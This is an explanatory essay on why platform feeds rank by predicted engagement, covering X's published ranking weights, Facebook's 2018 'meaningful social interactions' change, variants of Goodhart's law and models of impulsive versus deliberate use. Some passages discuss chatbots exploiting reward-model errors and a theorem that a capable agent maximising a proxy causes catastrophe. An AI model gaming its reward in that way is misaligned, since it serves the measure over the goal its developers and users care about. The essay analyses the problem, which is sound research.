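# Why platforms optimise engagement, and why diversity, divisiveness and long-run wellbeing are hard to optimise instead

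## How a platform's ranking system chooses what people see

Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok each hold far more posts and videos than any user could get through. A recommender system is software that picks a few dozen of them for one person at one moment and puts them in order. Until 2016, Twitter mostly used a chronological feed instead, which showed posts written or shared by the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most large platforms now use recommender systems, and the order matters because people stop scrolling before they reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to an essay by Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

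Platforms usually rank items by predicted engagement. Engagement is an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. Hardly anyone wants engagement for its own sake. A company wants revenue and users who come back, and perhaps some civic benefit as well. A user may want news of friends, to learn something, or a break from thinking about work. A target is what a designer or user cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The same quantity can be a target for one party and a proxy for another. For example, a company may want daily visits for their own sake, while for the visitor they are at best a rough sign that the visits were worth making. A proxy may also track its target well until someone optimises it, and then stop doing so, a tendency known as Goodhart's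 law.

Narayanan gives a practical reason why platforms don't rank posts directly by their effect on revenue or happiness. An algorithm has to decide what to show a particular person right now, and nobody has a good way to connect one such decision to either outcome months later. Engagement can be measured for every post shown, because the system can record whether the user interacted with it.

### From candidate posts to a feed

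When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidates, meaning posts it could show. It takes recent posts from accounts the user follows and usually adds some posts similar to those the user has engaged with before, written by strangers. It then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts by people the user has blocked.

A machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining candidate post, the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking, commenting on or sharing it. The model is trained on records of what people did with earlier posts.

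Those probabilities have to become one number before anything can go in order. The formula that does this is the value model, and at its core it is usually a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 20 for a share. A user has a 0.10 probability of liking post A, 0.01 of commenting on it and 0.002 of sharing it. For post B, the same user's probabilities are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01.

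- Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.002 = 0.24
- Post B: 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.03 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.55

The user sees B first, although they are twice as likely to like A. If all three weights are set to 1, post A scores 0.112 and post B scores 0.09, so A comes first even though the predictions haven't changed. The platform can check its predictions against what people do, but it has to decide how much each action is worth when it sets the weights.

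The system sorts the candidates by score, shows the top ones and records what the user taps, what they scroll past and how long each post stays on the screen. These records become training data for the next version of the model. They contain little information about posts that ranked too low to appear, so the model learns about people mostly from posts that earlier versions ranked high.

The best public account of how platforms set the weights is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a daylong workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Platforms often want the weights that would do most for long-term retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Finding them by experiment takes many large, long-running trials, so a platform can only try a small part of the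 possible combinations. Past data give more precise estimates, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways that are hard to correct for. Participants reached no consensus on the best method, but they tended to agree that actions that take more effort deserve more weight, such as a long comment over a short one.

### The ranking code that X has published

X, formerly Twitter, has put real numbers on all this. Its For You feed is what users see by default when they open the app. In the documentation that X (2026) issued with its May release, candidates come from followed accounts and from a similarity search across everyone else's posts. A transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots), which X adapted from the Grok-1 language model, predicts the probability of fifteen listed actions, and a weighted sum combines them. On 13 August X added the weights themselves.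 These are some of the values that Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, took from that release:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X's formula gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. It multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not by the number of likes or reports the post already has. A claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes, based on the ratio of the two weights, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct it. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like, so the weight on reports has to be very large to have a noticeable effect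 on the score. For example, if a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. With a weight of −0.5, the report would subtract only 0.000025.

A large weight partly corrects for an action's rarity, so it doesn't by itself mean that the company cares a great deal about that action. The published figures don't show how much of the weight is this correction.

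JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through of the August code made with the help of AI, traces several adjustments that follow the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%, so that one busy account can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. The system can move a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to measure how people react to it. Another step penalises posts that are too similar to one another. Of a few thousand candidates, 50 remain after ranking, and about 35 reach the screen after a last round of safety checks.

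X describes the system as free of "every single hand-engineered feature", which may be a fair description of what goes into the neural network, but somebody chose the weights and discounts in the configuration file. For example, JOPR follows one change from end to end in which X raised the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between two people who follow each other. A friend's post now moves up considerably if the viewer would probably reply to it, but hardly moves if the viewer would read it without replying.

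These weights change over time. If the commentator Mick's reading of the releases in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* is right, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 late in the year, and the weight on a like went from 0.5 to 0.708. Twitter first published its ranking formula in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted at the time that the file of weights had already changed once since its release. The published code is also incomplete. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the grounds that spammers would learn to get round them. The release is good evidence of how the formula works, but weaker evidence of what any given user will see next month.

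### Six kinds of measurement

Platforms can measure more than predicted likes and replies. Cunningham and colleagues sort the measurements platforms use into six kinds.

| Kind | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether users keep coming back | Daily or monthly active users |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality score | A rating of an item that does not depend on who is viewing it | Spam score, toxicity score |
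| Item-level survey | An answer to a question about one particular item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | An answer about a user's overall experience, attitudes or life, not tied to any item | Satisfaction with the platform, wellbeing |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user will see later | Block, mute, "see less like this" |

The line between engagement and controls is not always clear. Cunningham and colleagues class a like as engagement, even though it affects what appears later, because a control acts directly on the feed and because other people can see a like. The "not interested" button on X is a control by this definition, but X also predicts the probability that a viewer will press it and includes that probability in the value model alongside likes and replies.

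Survey answers can also enter the ranking formula as predictions. Only a small fraction of users are ever surveyed, so the platform trains a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. Meta's public documentation describes this for Facebook's Feed, which uses more than 100 prediction models. One of them estimates whether a user will find a post "worth your time". Others estimate whether the user will hide the post, report it or react to it with an angry face, and those predictions lower the post's ranking. Meta says it combines so many predictions because no single one measures value perfectly.

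Retention and user-level surveys are much harder to fit into the formula, because they describe a person and the value model scores a post. Someone who says in March that they feel lonelier than in January has scrolled past thousands of posts in between, and the platform can't tell from the answer which posts, if any, mattered. To use the answer in ranking, it first needs a way to trace it to particular posts. Much of the difficulty with long-run goals comes from this problem, whether or not the company wants to pursue them.

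Few people use the controls that platforms offer. On most platforms, at most a few per cent of users touch any control other than the follow button. Some participants at the workshop thought generative AI might help by letting people describe what they want in ordinary language, but others doubted that people who don't use the existing controls would write out their preferences. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced that Facebook users can now say in their own words what they want more or less of in Feed and Reels, and that recommendations adjust within the same session. The announcement doesn't include figures for how many people use these tools.

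### Four levels at which a platform can "maximise" something

People often say that a platform maximises engagement, time or profit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can mean four things, depending on which objective the speaker has in mind.

The highest level is the company goal, a total such as daily active users or revenue. Below it is the team goal, which typically runs for 6 to 12 months. The team measures its progress against a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get the new features. The difference between them and everyone else shows the effect of the team's work. The next level is the launch test, an experiment of perhaps one or two weeks that helps decide whether to release a particular change. It tends to track measures that respond quickly, such as clicks and posts viewed. The ranking formula is the lowest level and the only one that operates on a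 single post. It maximises the weighted sum.

There is some evidence that X, as a company, tries to maximise the time people spend on it. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced new models to predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that he also said "user active seconds" were reaching new highs almost every day. His choice to publicise this figure suggests that he values it, but it doesn't show that X optimises for it, and nobody outside the company has verified the figure.

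The claim does not hold within the ranking formula. The August weights give each predicted second of viewing 0.004. Suppose one post would hold a user for 30 seconds with no chance of a reply, and another would hold the same user for 10 seconds with a 4% chance of a reply. Ignoring every other term, the first post scores 0.12 and the second scores 0.24, made up of 0.04 for viewing and 0.20 for the possible reply. The formula therefore ranks the second post higher, even though it would be viewed for 20 fewer seconds. This example applies the raw weights to invented predictions, and JOPR warns that the real contribution of each term depends on how the model scales its outputs. Both statements can still be true, because replies may bring people back, and a formula that ranks the longer view lower today could produce more active seconds over a year. Only a holdout could settle whether it does,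 and X has published no such result.

The two middle levels can also give different results just because one is measured over a longer period. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. A launch test of the usual length would have ended while watch time was still down.

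## Goodhart's law and how a measure parts from its goal

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who worked on monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply, relying on relationships that had held in past data, and the relationships broke down. In his own account, reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disrupted the figures anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns looked worst for the quantities the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

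Campbell's law, which is arguably older, is about how people behave when a number affects their fortunes. According to the version in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The version of Goodhart's law that most people know was published by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she means the number people aim at, which is a proxy for what they care about. Her claim is much stronger than Goodhart's, since he only said "tend to".

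People use these sayings for at least three different faults, which need different repairs. One is that a proxy can be poor from the start. A platform might treat the seconds a post stays on screen as a sign that the reader learned something, but a badly written post also stays on screen for a long time because people have to read it twice. If time on screen and learning are only weakly correlated even in ordinary data, no strong correlation has collapsed, and the platform needs a different measurement.

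A proxy can also work well over its ordinary range but fail at very high values. Posts with ten comments may well be better than posts with none, but posts with 10,000 comments are mostly fights. Examining the extreme posts separately in old data can reveal this problem, and optimising less hard would help.

People can also game the proxy. Once publishers learn that comments bring them readers, they write posts to get comments. A test on last year's posts can't detect this, because nobody wrote those posts with the new formula in mind.

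### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant make finer distinctions, describing four ways in which the relationship between a metric and a goal can fail. In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only act on a metric M, so it admits whatever has an M above some threshold. For a feed, the platform is the regulator and the threshold is the score a post needs to be shown.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A platform predicts how much a viewer will enjoy each post, and every prediction is a little off. Posts reach the top of the feed partly because they are good and partly because the model overrated them, so on average viewers enjoy them less than predicted.

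Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measure leads to extreme cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Either the formula was too simple and fitted only ordinary cases, or things work differently at the extreme. Longer viewing time indicates interest for most videos, but six hours of viewing may mean that the viewer has fallen asleep.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Friends who comment on each other's posts tend to be close, so a platform might add a button that posts "Congratulations!" with one tap. The button would increase comments without making friends any closer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example from chatbots. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but training a chatbot to write longer answers doesn't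 make it more informative.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals, such as a page owner who ends every post with "Comment YES if you love your mum". Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to the possibly apocryphal story that people in India began breeding cobras after the British authorities paid a reward for dead ones.

Noise looks like the easiest of these to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests Bayes' rule, which in practice means discounting a high score according to how unreliable it is. A post that 9 out of 10 viewers liked should be discounted more than one that 9,000 out of 10,000 liked. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because the change can be sharp and there may be no sign of it in the ordinary data.

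The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this scheme on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional case doesn't feel like something the original law was about. The second objection seems historically right, because Goodhart described a relationship that broke when policymakers relied on it, which is closest to the causal variant. The regressional case is still worth working through, because every imperfect proxy has some noise and that noise does less damage than people tend to expect.

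### What ordinary noise does

A platform's score for a post is V + E, where V is the post's true value to a viewer and E is the error. Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They contribute equally to the variation in scores, so the best estimate of V for a post that scores s is s/2. The table gives averages for the posts that remain after looser and stricter cuts.

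| Share of posts kept | Mean score | Mean value, selecting on the score | Mean value, if the platform could select on V itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

Selecting the top 1% is realistic for a feed, since X keeps 50 posts out of a few thousand candidates. At that cutoff, the score overstates the selected posts' value by a factor of two, and the platform gets about 71% of the value it would have got by selecting with a perfect measure.

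Half of every gain in the score is real, however hard the platform selects. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule for a model of this kind, which is that the genuine share of the gain equals the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. Here the correlation is 0.71, so the genuine share is half. The paper also claims that only better proxies help, not stronger optimisation. That is too strong on its own figures, because the genuine gain keeps growing with stronger optimisation, from 1.24 to 1.88 to 2.38, even though its share stays fixed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward, which never happens here.

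The correlation between score and value does weaken, from 0.71 across all posts to about 0.30 within the top 1%, because the top posts all have similar scores. A researcher who looked only at posts shown in people's feeds might conclude that the score was nearly useless, even though ranking by it had raised the average value by 1.88. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "benign" for this pattern, in which the correlation within the selected group falls towards zero while the goal keeps rising.

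In this example, the Bayesian correction halves every score, which gives a better estimate of each post's value but leaves the posts in the same order. It would only reorder them if some scores were noisier than others.

### When a few errors are enormous

The benign result depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors almost impossible. Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for 999 posts in 1,000, and that the remaining one is a bait post, whose score is 20 points too high whatever its value. The top 10% by score now has a mean value of about 1.74 and the top 1% has about 2.43, which is better than under normal noise. But the top 0.1% consists entirely of bait, and its mean value is 0, the same as for posts picked at random. (An error capped at 20 is not strictly heavy-tailed, but over this range it has the same effect.)

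A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error has a heavy tail, selecting ever harder on the proxy can bring the average value back to its level before selection. The proof assumes that the value V and the error E are independent, and that V has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than E.

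Suppose a post's score is the sum of its value, V, and an error, E. If V and E are both normal, the most likely way to get a score of 6 is 3 from each, so a high score is good evidence of high value. If E has a heavy tail and V doesn't, the most likely way to get a score of 100 is an ordinary V and an error of nearly 100. A very high score is then evidence of a large error and almost no evidence about the post's value. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average value rises without bound as the score rises.

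Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in chatbots, which developers often train against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. As a safeguard, developers commonly penalise the chatbot for drifting away from its original behaviour. This gives no guarantee when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because the chatbot can get a huge average reward from very rare answers with gigantic errors, and such rare changes incur almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but it is weaker evidence about the errors, which they could not observe directly and suspect are not independent of the true value.

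Stricter selection on a proxy can become counterproductive surprisingly early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal with a fixed maximum and an error that follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the average goal rises and then falls sharply back to its starting level. Their rule of thumb for long-tailed errors is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the items, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about the top half. With 0.99, it means keeping the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no engagement measure comes near. The rule doesn't apply in every case. In one of their numerical examples, the goal also had a power-law tail, though a thinner one than the error, and the harm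 only set in at around the top one in four million.

The assumption that the error is independent of the goal may be the weakest one here. In the bait example, the bait posts were of average quality. If they were worth −2 on average, the top 0.1% would also be worth −2, which is worse than picking posts at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where the largest errors tend to occur on the items with the lowest value, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum instead of back to its average. Oddly, the goal falls faster in their construction when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm selection does.

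El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a toy recommender in which users' tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The designer knows the users' original taste but underestimates how easily it shifts. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Yet the algorithm that did best on the designer's measure scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. The size of the gap depends on the numbers El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose, and they don't offer the model as compelling evidence about real platforms. It does show that the algorithm that does best on a measure can do very badly on the true goal, even when the measure and the goal are well correlated.

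### When the proxy leaves something out

Even without measurement error, a proxy can capture only part of the goal and leave out the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a designer who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that optimises only some of them.

One of their examples is a feed whose designer cares equally about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because they are the easiest to measure. The figures below use an invented starting point and assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

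| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the feed started with too little of what the proxy measures. Past the middle row, each further gain in revenue and engagement is worth less than the diversity and wellbeing lost.

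The general argument runs as follows.

1. Utility rises with every attribute, but so does the use of some limited resource. When the resource runs out, more of one attribute means less of another.
2. Suppose the machine has finished optimising and some omitted attribute is still above its lowest possible level. The machine could lower that attribute a little and spend the freed resource on something in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the machine had not finished after all. Every omitted attribute must therefore end at its floor.
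3. That alone isn't a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem adds a condition on the designer's preferences, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way for this to hold.
4. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, utility ends up below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designer chose for the proxy.

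The model is pessimistic in two ways. In it, the machine optimises one fixed proxy to the limit, which no platform does. Its result also holds only when the attributes compete with each other. A badly built feed may show posts that are neither profitable nor good for anyone, and replacing those can improve all four numbers at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. The machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility, but nobody has a full list of those attributes. Alternatively, the designer could keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes where a little more would currently do the most good. In the table, these are revenue and engagement quality at the start, and diversity and wellbeing if the feed overshoots the middle row. This second remedy works if the machine doesn't waste resources and moves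 slowly compared with the designer's checks. If the machine can waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

The second remedy still requires the designer to measure diversity and wellbeing, but the measurements don't have to be good enough for ranking individual posts. An occasional survey could be enough for a platform to know when to change the formula.

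A related failure comes from treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a task in which an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, and then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent maximises its proxy reward by staying there permanently. The example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But comments between friends are also a means, and Facebook built its 2018 ranking change around them.

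### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passively consumed articles and videos. He cited research suggesting that passive consumption was worse for people's wellbeing, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. The fullest account of what followed is *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on leaked internal documents. According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people might eventually stop using the platform.

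Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and awarded points for each interaction on a post.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to Nieman Lab (2021), reactions, including both the heart and the angry face, earned five times as many points as a like because Facebook took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression. CNN Business quotes an internal note from December 2017 in which staff ask how they can use "rigorous research and science" to set such weights in little over a month.

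Publishers noticed what the formula favoured. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals struggled. He said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so it had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's data scientists took the email seriously and cited it in a memo.

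Political parties adapted too. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone, but these accounts are more believable because they are rather embarrassing to give.

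Facebook's internal results were mixed. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and these posts were more trustworthy. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had fallen. Researchers traced much of the harm to the weight given to reshares, and found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts.

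The data scientists proposed several fixes. The most promising was to cut "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the system expected people to comment on or reshare further down a chain of shares. Early tests suggested that this reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook did it for civic and health posts. According to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg was open to testing further cuts but would not launch them "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

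Facebook disputes much of the interpretation. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, and that research shows they had been growing for decades. A spokeswoman told CNN Business that it was not a "sea change", because the feed already considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had done significant research and tested various versions. According to Canal Meio, another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company still aimed to encourage interaction between family and friends and continually refined the formula.

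Stone's point is fair but limited. About 14 months after the change, NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, found that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent on Facebook. Nieman Lab cautioned that such content might have increased regardless of the algorithm. Several kinds of evidence support the narrower claim in the internal documents that the formula gave publishers and parties a reason to be angrier.

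Whether MSI is a case of Goodhart's law depends on what Facebook wanted to achieve. If it mainly wanted more commenting, the proxy and the target were almost the same, and the change worked. If it wanted people to feel better and have stronger friendships, MSI was a flawed proxy. Facebook had to guess the weights in a hurry, the most-commented posts were often arguments between strangers, and publishers then produced more of them. Zuckerberg's condition for the repair shows that by 2020 a loss of MSI had become an argument against a change in its own right, although the company had introduced the measure to serve another goal.

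### When optimising a proxy keeps helping

Strathern's claim that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target doesn't always hold. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce the familiar pattern in which quality rises and then falls. It reports four patterns from earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among a model's outputs: quality can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve.

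In the simplest safe case, a proxy gets the amounts wrong but the order right. If every score is 10 points too high, the same posts still rank highest, and no amount of selection does any harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that errors that preserve the order may still slow learning during training, for example when the scores are so close together that the system gets little indication of which way to improve.

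A proxy with real errors can also keep working. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal reduce the gain from optimising the proxy but never reverse it. Some dependence is tolerable too. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's model, where the goal and the error are normally distributed, the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does. If the error varies more and tends to be large where the goal is low, the proxy can be negatively correlated with the goal, and then even mild selection on the proxy lowers the goal.

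The proxy does better still if the goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between proxy and goal among the top items then approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. A feed might be in this position if a few posts, such as a job advert that changes somebody's life, were worth far more than the rest, and the ranking errors were modest by comparison.

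Where none of this holds, the platform can limit how hard it optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves a more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' law, that however little information the designer can supply, some proxy will improve on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. The theorem doesn't identify that proxy.

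None of these results covers publishers who rewrite their posts in response to the ranking. A correlation measured before the launch is weak evidence about posts that people wrote after it. *CHASE* (2026) studies this by letting a whole population of content adapt repeatedly to a ranking system, so that later content competes with the adapted content.

So a platform has to keep checking whether its proxy still tracks its goal. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact formula for one round of a simple method in which a system imitates its past successes. If a proxy defines success, the round improves the true outcome at a given decision only when, among the options the system currently takes, those that do better on the proxy also tend to do better on the goal. After the round, the system takes different options, so the correlation may have changed. Facebook ran this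 kind of check with surveys in the summer of 2018. The results were negative, but the company did not cut the downstream boost for civic and health posts until almost two years later.

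## What engagement shows, and fails to show, about what people want

In the summer of 2018 many Facebook users told surveys that their feeds had got worse, although the new formula had mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Somebody who trusts behaviour more than words might conclude that the feed had improved and the surveys were misleading. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

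1. When people choose between options, they pick the one they prefer.
2. Clicking, watching and commenting are choices.
3. So engagement shows what people prefer.
4. People are better off when they get what they prefer.
5. So a feed that maximises engagement makes its users better off.

Engagement is an imperfect guide to what people want, partly because it can be unclear what they have chosen. People click on a video because of its title and picture, before they have seen the video. Someone who comments to correct a false claim may well not want more posts like it. People also choose only from what the platform shows them, so a click shows at most that one post looked better than its neighbours. Platforms can reduce these problems with better measurement, for example by ignoring clicks on videos that people abandon after a few seconds.

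The assumption that people choose what they prefer is harder to defend, because people often do things they would rather not do. The conclusion can also fail when everybody chooses sensibly, since one person's use of a platform can leave others worse off if they stay away.

"Preference" has at least three meanings here. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's behaviour. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. A reflective preference is what they would want after thinking it over, knowing the relevant facts. For example, a man watches celebrity arguments for 40 minutes every evening but says in a survey that he wants more science videos. On reflection, he might decide that 15 minutes of celebrity arguments is a fine way to end the day. Nobody can observe his reflective preference directly, so his viewing record and his survey answer are both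 proxies for it, and they are inaccurate in different ways.

### Two selves sharing one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. The paper models a feed run by a similarly well-meaning platform, which only wants its users to be happy but can only see how long they stay.

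Each user has a deliberate self, which plans ahead, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. The user sees one item after another.

- While the deliberate self is interested, each item is worth v on average. It also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- After each item, the deliberate self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
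- Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness".
- The deliberate self decides whether to open the app at all, and it correctly predicts how sessions tend to go.

Two formulas follow for a user who opens the app:

average items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

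The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the deliberate self wants. The second covers the part after that self has lost interest, when each item subtracts W and adds no value. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away.

Here is what happens when a platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, with W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session | Net benefit to the user |
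|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises until the app is worth nothing to the user, then drops to zero when the user quits "cold turkey". Until then, the platform sees steady success.

The platform could also have reached ten items per session by making its content interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.9, the average session is again ten items, but it's worth 10 to the user instead of 0. More detailed records of session length don't distinguish these cases, because swapping the values of p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. With v = 4, for example, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 is worth 14 to the user, and one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 is worth 2.

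### When engagement is a good guide

Whether engagement and benefit rise together depends on what content the platform has to choose from. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to food. Making a salad tastier may get people to eat more of something good for them, but making sweets tastier won't. Many cases fall in between, because things that hook people are often enjoyable too. Suppose that in the example above, v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's net benefit then rises with engagement until moreishness reaches about 0.55, where sessions last about 6 items and the net benefit is 6.5. Engagement keeps rising until moreishness reaches about 0.90, where sessions last 14.5 items and the net benefit is zero.

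Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, then it is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen without any weakness of will, as when people watch a series of long instructional videos to learn something one short video could have covered.

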